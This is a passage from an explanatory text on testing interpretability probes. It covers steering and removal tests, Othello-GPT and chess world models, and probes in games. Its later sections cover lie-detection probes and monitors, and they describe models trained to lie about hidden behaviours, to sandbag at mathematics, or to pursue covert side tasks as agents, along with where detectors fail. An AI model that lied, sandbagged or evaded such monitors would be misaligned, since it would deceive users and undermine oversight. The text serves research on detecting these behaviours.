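The test then takes four steps:

1. Run the system normally and record the probability of each action.
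2. Run it again, replacing *h* with *h*′ at the layer the probe reads, and let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Run the unedited system on a matched case in which the new value is true. In poker, this could be the same hand with a stronger card for the opponent, who bets accordingly.
4. Check whether the edit moved the action probabilities from those in step 1 towards those in step 3.

A common measure for the last step is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities *P* and *Q*:

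*d*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₐ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|.

Suppose a poker agent that can only call or fold normally folds 20% of the time, and 80% in the matched case. If it folds 35% of the time after the edit, the distance to the matched case has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.45, so steering has covered a quarter of the gap. Without the matched case, the builder would know only that the behaviour had changed. A large enough push in almost any direction can change behaviour, so pushing equally far in random directions is also a useful control.

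In a removal test, the builder erases what the probe reads and looks at what the system can no longer do. With μ as the average state, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·(*h* − μ) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

Afterwards *w*·*h*′ equals *w*·μ in every case, so the probe's output is constant. But *z* may still be predictable from another direction, so the builder should fit a new probe to the edited states, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats the baselines. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much harm comes from the editing itself.

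Steering tests whether changing the reading is enough to change the behaviour, while removal tests whether the behaviour requires what the probe reads. A system can pass either test and fail the other.

### How these tests can mislead

Removing the quantity a probe reads may not change the system's behavior, because the state may hold a second copy. Suppose two activations both equal *z*, the probe reads only one of them, and the agent folds if either exceeds 0.5. Setting the activation the probe reads to its average, 0.3, changes nothing, because the other copy still triggers the fold whenever *z* exceeds 0.5. A refitted probe would find this copy, but it could miss one that the network stores in a nonlinear form or that later layers recompute from earlier tokens.

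The opposite error happens when the direction carries other information too. If the activation equals *z* + *v*, where *v* is the strength of the agent's own hand, removing the direction erases part of both. The agent then plays worse, perhaps only because it has lost information about its own hand. Probing for *v* before and after the edit would detect this loss.

Steering can cause similar damage, because the best direction for reading a quantity is often not the direction in which the state moves when the quantity changes. In the earlier example, one activation equals *z* + *u* and another equals *u*, so a good probe for *z* subtracts the second from the first. Adding its weights, (1, −1), to the state raises the first activation by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which would normally happen only if *z* rose by 2 and *u* fell by 1. Any change in behaviour could therefore be due to *u*. The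 difference of class means, which points along (1, 0), is a worse probe here but a better steering vector.

The size of the push also matters. A small push may have no effect, and a very large one produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training, so the behaviour can break down for reasons unrelated to *z*.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these tests is on a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move.

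After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games starting with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The moves determine the board exactly, so 100% accuracy is possible in principle, and any errors come from the network or the probe. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of 47%.

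| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, did far better, but only on the trained networks. Evidently they could not compute the board just because a state preserved the moves, so training must have contributed a good deal to their accuracy.

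#### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the state until the probe gave the desired board *B*′, which differed from the original in one square:

*x*′ ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*.

Here *x* is the state after the latest move, *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *L* is the error of that output measured against *B*′, and α is the step size. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, and the rules of the game give the correct list for the edited board. The matched case in the steering test therefore doesn't require another run of the network.

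The error count for each position is the number of illegal moves among the network's top *N* predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit, while its original predictions, scored against the edited board, averaged 2.68. Each wrong prediction counts twice, because it includes an illegal move and leaves out a legal one, so 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 positions.

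The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is stronger evidence because such boards cannot have appeared in training, so the network's predictions must have come from applying something like the rules to the edited squares.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc on square C4 at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. That layer still received the unedited states from earlier moves, so it could recompute the original colour. Repeating the edit at five consecutive layers, ending with the last, worked best. Someone who had edited only one layer and seen little effect might have concluded that the network did not use its representation of the board.

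The same edits can show which parts of a hidden quantity matter for a particular action. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's most probable move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered for the network trained on championship games, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

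#### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white, and linear probes then worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that accuracy with these labels rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. Linear probes could read the board even in a network with only one layer.

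The reason is that a disc's colour depends on two quantities multiplied together. Let *m* be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, which no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can produce. A linear probe for colour can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones but can do no better than chance on the colour of a disc. If it were wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold a disc, its error would be about 23.5%, close to what Li and colleagues found.

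Their nonlinear probes could compute the product, so they were doing part of the computation that they seemed to find in the network. The edits still succeeded because whose turn it is stays fixed during an edit, so turning a black disc white is the same as turning a player's own disc into the opponent's. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could control the network's behaviour by vector addition instead of gradient descent.

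#### Removing parts of the network

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a removal test on individual units instead of a probe's direction. The researchers first fitted decision trees to predict each unit's activation from the board. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, a small tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. Some of these units respond when a move becomes legal along a certain line, such as a diagonal.

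For each square, Singh and colleagues set the units for one such line to zero and looked at two sets of positions. In the first set, the move to that square was legal because of that line, and in the second because of a different line. The second set is a good control for damage, since an edit that merely disrupted the network would harm predictions in both. With the 16 middle squares excluded, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first set and 8% of the second.

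So in most positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the units that seemed responsible for it. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute. Nanda and colleagues likewise found hints of multiple circuits for predicting legal moves late in the game. A test that removed only one of these circuits would understate how much the network relies on the information.

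### Chess, and whether the board is coherent

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended this work to chess, using a network trained to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes could again read the board, and editing the network's internal state changed its representation of the board. The network also encoded the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. Skill is closer to the hidden quantities that most builders care about, because the moves give only partial evidence of it. Adding a vector for high skill raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times. Damage to the network can't easily explain this improvement, since a disrupted network should play worse.

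A network may lack a consistent model of the game even when a probe reads the board almost perfectly and edits to the network's internal state have the expected effect. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs no probe. When two different lists of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a consistent model should accept the same ones after either list. If the lists lead to different positions, a continuation may be legal after only one of them, and the network should accept it only after that list.

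An Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Yet Li and colleagues' probes had read over 90% of the squares correctly in their own championship network. Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap between probe accuracy and test results in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. These networks nearly always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually identify the current intersection, but the street map implied by the networks' outputs contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the accuracy of one network's directions fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

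These results are compatible with the editing experiments. An edit tests whether one feature of the state affects the next action in one situation. Edits can succeed in every case tested even if the network also relies on details that should not matter, such as the order of the moves. Someone who wants to rely on a decoded board over many moves should also test for coherence.

### Language models in strategic games

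Othello-GPT does little apart from tracking a board. Sobotka and colleagues asked whether general-purpose language models act on the hidden quantities that probes can read from them. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three games:

- In matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives their points. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
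- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each get one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden quantity is an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the fourth, the chameleon, tries to blend in. The hidden quantities are the word and the chameleon's identity.

The researchers compared linear probes with "verbal probes", in which they asked the model for its estimate. The linear probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons. Two of the five were in matrix games, and one of those concerned the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating.

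The secret word was the exception. Sobotka and colleagues had no trained probe for it, so they measured how closely the state matched the model's own vectors for the candidate words.

The gap between probes and verbal answers is partly due to training. For the matrix games, the probe was trained on about 2,600 labelled games, while the model answered without any examples. In those games, the opponent's probability of choosing A was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the opponent has played A in all three rounds so far, the best estimate is therefore (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%, rather than the observed 100%. A probe can learn this adjustment from its labels, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the model should make it.

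#### Comparing with the raw inputs

Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the payoffs and past actions in Llama's prompts for the matrix games. This predictor did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did well above chance. This suggests that Llama had done some real computation on these quantities, since neither is a weighted sum of the inputs.

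The raw-input predictor was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's probability of choosing A, which is not surprising because counting the opponent's past choices already gives a good estimate. The internal state may hold little more about this probability than a tally of those choices, but the matrix-game experiments used the same probability to test whether the models act on their beliefs.

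#### Steering the models

To steer the model, the researchers added the probe's weights to its state, scaled by a factor they had chosen on 50 separate trials. In poker, for example, this pushed the model towards a higher estimate of the opponent's card. In the matched case, the opponent really held a higher card and had played accordingly. The researchers counted how often the edit brought the model's action probabilities closer to those in that case, which would happen about half the time by chance.

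It happened in around 70% of 300 trials in the matrix games, and around 50% of the time for gpt-oss in poker. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also worked no better than chance, but we can conclude little from this, because the direction came from the untrained readout that had already failed as a probe.

The 70% is well above chance, so the direction probably affects the models' choices in matrix games. However, a trial counts as a success however small the movement. Sobotka and colleagues describe the causal influence as weak. They leave open whether the models are bad at turning a good estimate into actions or base their actions on a richer representation, of which the probe's direction is only a part.

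Another possibility, suggested by the Othello experiments, is that Llama's later layers recomputed its original estimate of the opponent's strategy from the history in the prompt. In the matrix games, the researchers steered at the layer they had chosen for the probe. The best layer for reading the opponent's strategy was layer 10 of 80, which left 70 layers after the edit. Repeating the edit at later layers would test this explanation.

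Other evidence suggests that the models do not always use the quantity the probe reads when they act. In the hardest version of the matrix games, the opponent's two possible types differed only in their payoffs. Probes identified the type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. Poor probe accuracy therefore does not show that a model will play badly.

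#### What the decoded belief would have earned

The remaining test leaves the state alone and asks how many points a player could have earned by acting on the decoded belief. Let *q*(*a*′) be the decoded probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) the points for playing *a* against it. The best response is the action *a* that maximises

Σ *q*(*a*′) *u*(*a*, *a*′),

summed over the opponent's actions *a*′.

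In one of the paper's example games, playing A earns 3.7 points against A and 9.1 against B, while playing B earns 8.5 against A and 4.2 against B. If the probe estimates a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, playing A earns an average of 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.3 points, and playing B earns 7.2. B is the better choice whenever that chance is above 50.5%, so the estimate can be well off and still lead to the better choice.

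The best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games, for all three models. The models usually give some probability to both actions, so their expected payoff lies between those of A and B. Always picking the better action beats any such mixture, even if only slightly. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action, rather than how much more it would have earned.

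Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The conclusion also held when each model's mixture of actions was replaced with its single most likely action.

This result needs no causal claim, because it only compares the payoff the model got with the payoff available from information in its state. It holds whether the model used the probe's direction, a copy of it or something else. When the model chose, its state contained information that supported a better choice. The steering result, though, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the edit changed the right thing.

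The payoff result is therefore evidence that the models played badly given what they could have known, but it is weaker evidence about what happened inside them. The raw-input predictor nearly matched the probe on this quantity, so a simple program that counted the opponent's moves would probably have earned almost as much as the probe. The result doesn't show that the models formed a belief and then ignored it.

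Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter A and not with whichever action came first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it did not consistently improve their payoffs.

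Newer models have less of this problem in simple games. Sobotka and colleagues could not read GPT-5.4 mini's internal state, so they used its stated beliefs instead. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

The choice of behaviour to measure matters too. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering vectors at the same strength while four open models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour in the task. A builder who steers a model and checks only its self-reports may therefore learn little about how it will behave.

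### Truth probes and personas

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. If a model's answers depended on the direction the probe reads, builders could use the probe to check whether the model believes what it says. A forum post from November 2026, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), suggests that the answers may not depend on that direction. Ghosh asked models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings of these falsehoods also shifted toward true.

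When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the acceptance rate from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% smaller effect would still have left the rate at about 57%. This weakens the case that the persona changes the answer by changing what the model represents as true, although the previous result looks like good evidence for it when taken alone.

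Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So a probe there can predict the answer very well and still read something that the answer hardly depends on.

This is an early result, and Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and the models could also hold the same information in a nonlinear form, which would remain after the linear directions were removed.

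An earlier experiment found that answers can change with much less movement in the probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models 15 historical personas, including Darwin and Aristotle. They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the persona 98% of the time, but the scores for falsehoods the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05.

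The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the personas shifted the scores in favour of falsehoods that the historical figure would have believed over ones he would have rejected. The scores therefore partly reflected the persona's beliefs, but not enough for the probes to classify the falsehoods as true. Neither experiment supports the idea that a persona's answers depend mainly on the truth direction.

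Training can also move the direction. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more widely. In Llama, the truth probes fitted before and after this training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Prompts may move the direction too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona the model has been given.

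A direction fitted on a model's default persona may therefore be the wrong one to remove once the persona changes. If removing it doesn't change the model's behavior, a builder should refit the probe under the new persona, remove that direction too, and run the test again before concluding that the model doesn't use the quantity.

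## Testing on unfamiliar data: probes for lies

The rummy probe was trained on games from one simulator and tested on other games from the same simulator. Many probes in use are applied to data that differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. In that case, a good score on familiar data is a poor guide to how well the probe will do.

Lies are especially hard to detect with probes. Researchers worry most about lies that a highly capable model might tell to hide its own goals, but they have hardly any confirmed examples to train on. They have to create examples themselves and hope that what the probe learns also applies to the lies they worry about. The labels are also doubtful, because researchers have no record of what the model believes.

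### False statements, instructed lies and knowing falsehoods

A lie probe should flag a statement only if the model believes it is false. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may have the fact wrong, in which case the probe should not flag the answer. Or it may believe the capital is Canberra and answer "Sydney" anyway, with or without an instruction to answer incorrectly. Instructed lies should usually be flagged too, unless the instruction changes the model's belief.

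Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a knowing falsehood. Their definition requires no intent to deceive, and the statement may even happen to be true, as long as the model believes it is false. They accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief to a model:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model asserts it once researchers make the smallest change that removes the pressure to say otherwise.
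3. The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted well without taking it to be true.

When the conversation contains evidence that a statement is false, the transcript alone is enough to label it, and the label holds for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these cases contextual falsehoods and all others introspective. In an introspective case, two models can give identical denials, one a lie and the other honest. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart, so a probe could help most with these cases, but they are also the hardest to label.

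To establish what a model believes, testers usually question it in a neutral setting. In a lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered, the organisers asked the model about a topic several times without pressure to lie, then labelled its later statements by comparing them with the belief it had consistently expressed. However, the model may not hold the same belief in both settings. Ghosh found, for example, that personas shift the readings of truth probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) therefore gave another model full information about how each candidate lie arose and had it review the label. The review changed about a quarter of the labels.

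### Designing a transfer test

A random split of the examples puts the same topics, prompt templates and kinds of lie in both the training and test sets. To test whether a probe transfers to unfamiliar data, its builder has to hold out whole groups, such as every example on one topic.

| Held out | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|
| Topics | The probe relied on the subject matter |
| Styles | The probe relied on wording or format |
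| Tasks or kinds of lie | The probe learned something specific to the ones it saw |
| Models | The choice of layer, data or settings suited only some models |

A probe's weights can't be reused in an unrelated model, because its activations are different. To test on a held-out model, a builder therefore chooses the training recipe using other models, then fits a new probe on the held-out one without further tuning. A builder can also probe one model while it processes another's text. *AgentDecept* (2026) probed GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed records of Gemini's actions as an agent.

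Hopkins and colleagues elicited lies in 12 settings, then trained detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. The detectors were whole Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied. On the types used in training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting a model without this training. Splitting the examples at random would have produced only the 0.95 and missed the weaker result on unfamiliar types. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Detectors trained on one type of lie, in which the model falsely claimed to lack an ability, also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

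The probe also has to stay frozen during the test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the instruction and refitted a truth probe for each one on conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under one reference wording and then frozen, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with the ally. Refitting can help show whether information is still in the state, but it can't show how well an existing probe will work on new data.

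Finally, the builder should fix the threshold before the test. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few lies at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When flags on neutral turns were limited to 1%, it caught 18.9% of those runs.

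A small mistake in setting a probe's threshold can change a headline result. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the threshold using whole responses instead, and the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

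### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most thorough transfer test so far of whether lie detectors that work on instructed lies also work on models trained to lie. They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns from half-finished facts that come after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and averages its scores over the model's response.
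- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the token with which the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied in its last message. In its training cases, models are honest, lie and confess, or lie and double down.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier uses telemetry instead of activations. Researchers ask the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to its response, and a logistic regression reads how strongly it leans towards yes on each.
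- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10.

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of the two probes and the classifier so that each flagged 1% of ordinary responses. For the judge, they chose a rating of 8 or more in advance. Their main measure was balanced accuracy,

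½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate),

which is 0.5 for guessing.

The prompted test used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers asked each question again with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and with one of 64 that encourage lying, by means ranging from pressure to direct instruction. This gave about 5,000 cases. They tuned the detectors on different questions and prompts. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the classifier. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

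#### Building models with verified beliefs

Testing a probe on lies that a model was trained to tell requires knowing that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. It claimed to have hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

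They therefore trained their own test models from those two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters. For each hidden behaviour, they described it in a prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions, and had another model tidy them up. They then fine-tuned the original model on the results with the prompt removed. Seven behaviours on two models gave 14 test models, and they dropped one that did not lie consistently, leaving 13. Some believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny it when asked. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics when the questions are in English, or make up citations.

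To check that the models held the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Training on that reasoning could still have taught the models to write about a belief without holding it. The researchers therefore gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks that depended on the belief but didn't ask about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models used the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on the older Qwen model and in 78% when built on the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

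For the test, the researchers asked each model about its hidden behaviour and about things it had no reason to lie about. For example, they asked a gender model whether it knew the user's gender and whether it knew their hair colour.

#### The drop on trained models

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
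| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models. It had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two Qwen models before this training.

The size of the drops is approximate. Cooney and colleagues say the prompted figures come from the same models, but in their detailed results the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models, which doesn't fit a median of 0.81. That probe may have lost more than the table shows.

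The two probes have the same AUROC on the trained models, so they ranked the cases about equally well. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is lower largely because of its threshold. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. But finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, which a user wouldn't have, so 0.52 is the better estimate of the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy in practice.

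Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors on every test model, so the drop can't be due to fine-tuning moving a direction the probe had learned earlier. To separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour, they also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hold and deny the gender belief. The Apollo probe and the classifier were again at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it was trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning. This control covers only one behaviour and one base model.

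Cooney and colleagues point out that the judge's lead comes partly from how they built the test. They selected for beliefs that were visible in written reasoning, which the judge reads. When a model writes no reasoning, the judge has little evidence to use, and on Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.53 even on prompted lies. This problem is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes what it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Any verified test set therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect.

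Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several, since a moderate signal would be enough for that. Real lies might be harder or easier to detect than the ones in these tests, because the test models learned by imitating prompted behaviour and nobody trained them to evade the detectors.

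### FIBS and SynthDeception

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got much better results in October 2026 with more training data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts include a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Nearly all the falsehoods are contextual, so the labels take little work to produce and can be reused. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

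They trained four types of probe on six layers spread between 30% and 90% of a model's depth:

- an average of linear probes, one per layer
- an average of small multilayer networks, one per layer
- a probe that combines the layers and uses the mean and covariance of the result over many tokens
- an "axial" probe, a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

In use, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference,

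*c* = *g*(*h* with "Yes") − *g*(*h* with "No").

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

#### Transfer to agents

The first transfer test used agents working with software tools. Some had only an ordinary task, while others also had instructions to carry out a side task the user had not requested. A language model labelled each step, and the probes had to distinguish steps at or after the start of the side task from all other steps. FIBS contains short, mostly artificial conversations, so the agent data differed greatly from it.

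On 700 runs in the SHADE-Arena environment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On 3,140 runs in BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the covariance probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

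These comparisons favour the probes somewhat. The monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, whereas the activations can carry information about the agent's instructions. The test limits this advantage by counting steps before the side task begins as harmless, even though the instructions are already present. The researchers set the thresholds using the test's own harmless steps, so the detection rates assume that a user could set an equally good threshold beforehand. They also asked a more specific question in BashArena, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the vaguer one caused false alarms on its long runs. A user who doesn't know what to look for could not tailor the question this way.

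#### Transfer to introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, which hardly appear in FIBS. In one test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge from another developer rated the answers. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers kept only answers that the judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which left out the hardest cases.

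They also retested seven of the Security Institute's trained models and added one of their own. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the mathematics model. The median was 0.908, compared with the 0.75 Cooney and colleagues reported for their probes.

The larger dataset may not be what made the difference. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the model's own answer to the follow-up question, measured as

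log *p*(admitting reply) − log *p*(denying reply).

This method needs no training data, yet its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's. The evaluation included only lies that a reasoning monitor flagged and honest denials that it did not, which probably made the cases easier. The results are good evidence that information about the lie can be extracted from these models, though they do little to show that this requires training on FIBS.

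Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also turns the denial into a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on. They interpret a failure on their own test model similarly. That model promotes one company only to enterprise customers, and the probe scored 0.997 on its denials to them but 0.75 on the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. But if a probe's misses count as evidence that the model lacked the belief, the test can't show that the probe is wrong, so claims about what the model believes need evidence that doesn't depend on the probe.

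Their follow-up, *SynthDeception* (November 2026), addresses a weakness of FIBS, which consists mostly of simple or unrealistic settings. It is a synthetic dataset of realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes for deception and sabotage, and to test how well the FIBS probes perform on it as models get larger. The second use is the cleaner transfer test because the FIBS probes were trained on a different dataset. However, both datasets come from the same organisation, so they may share assumptions about what deception looks like.

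### Why transfer fails

Probes may fail on unfamiliar data because their training data are too narrow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, they had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data. The activations must already have contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original training data had not trained the probes to ignore style.

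Training on more varied data has helped less with new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues combined datasets and saw no improvement on held-out types. Most of their detectors' gains came from the first 400 examples. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on a more varied collection, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on one model and rose from 0.85 to 0.91 on another.

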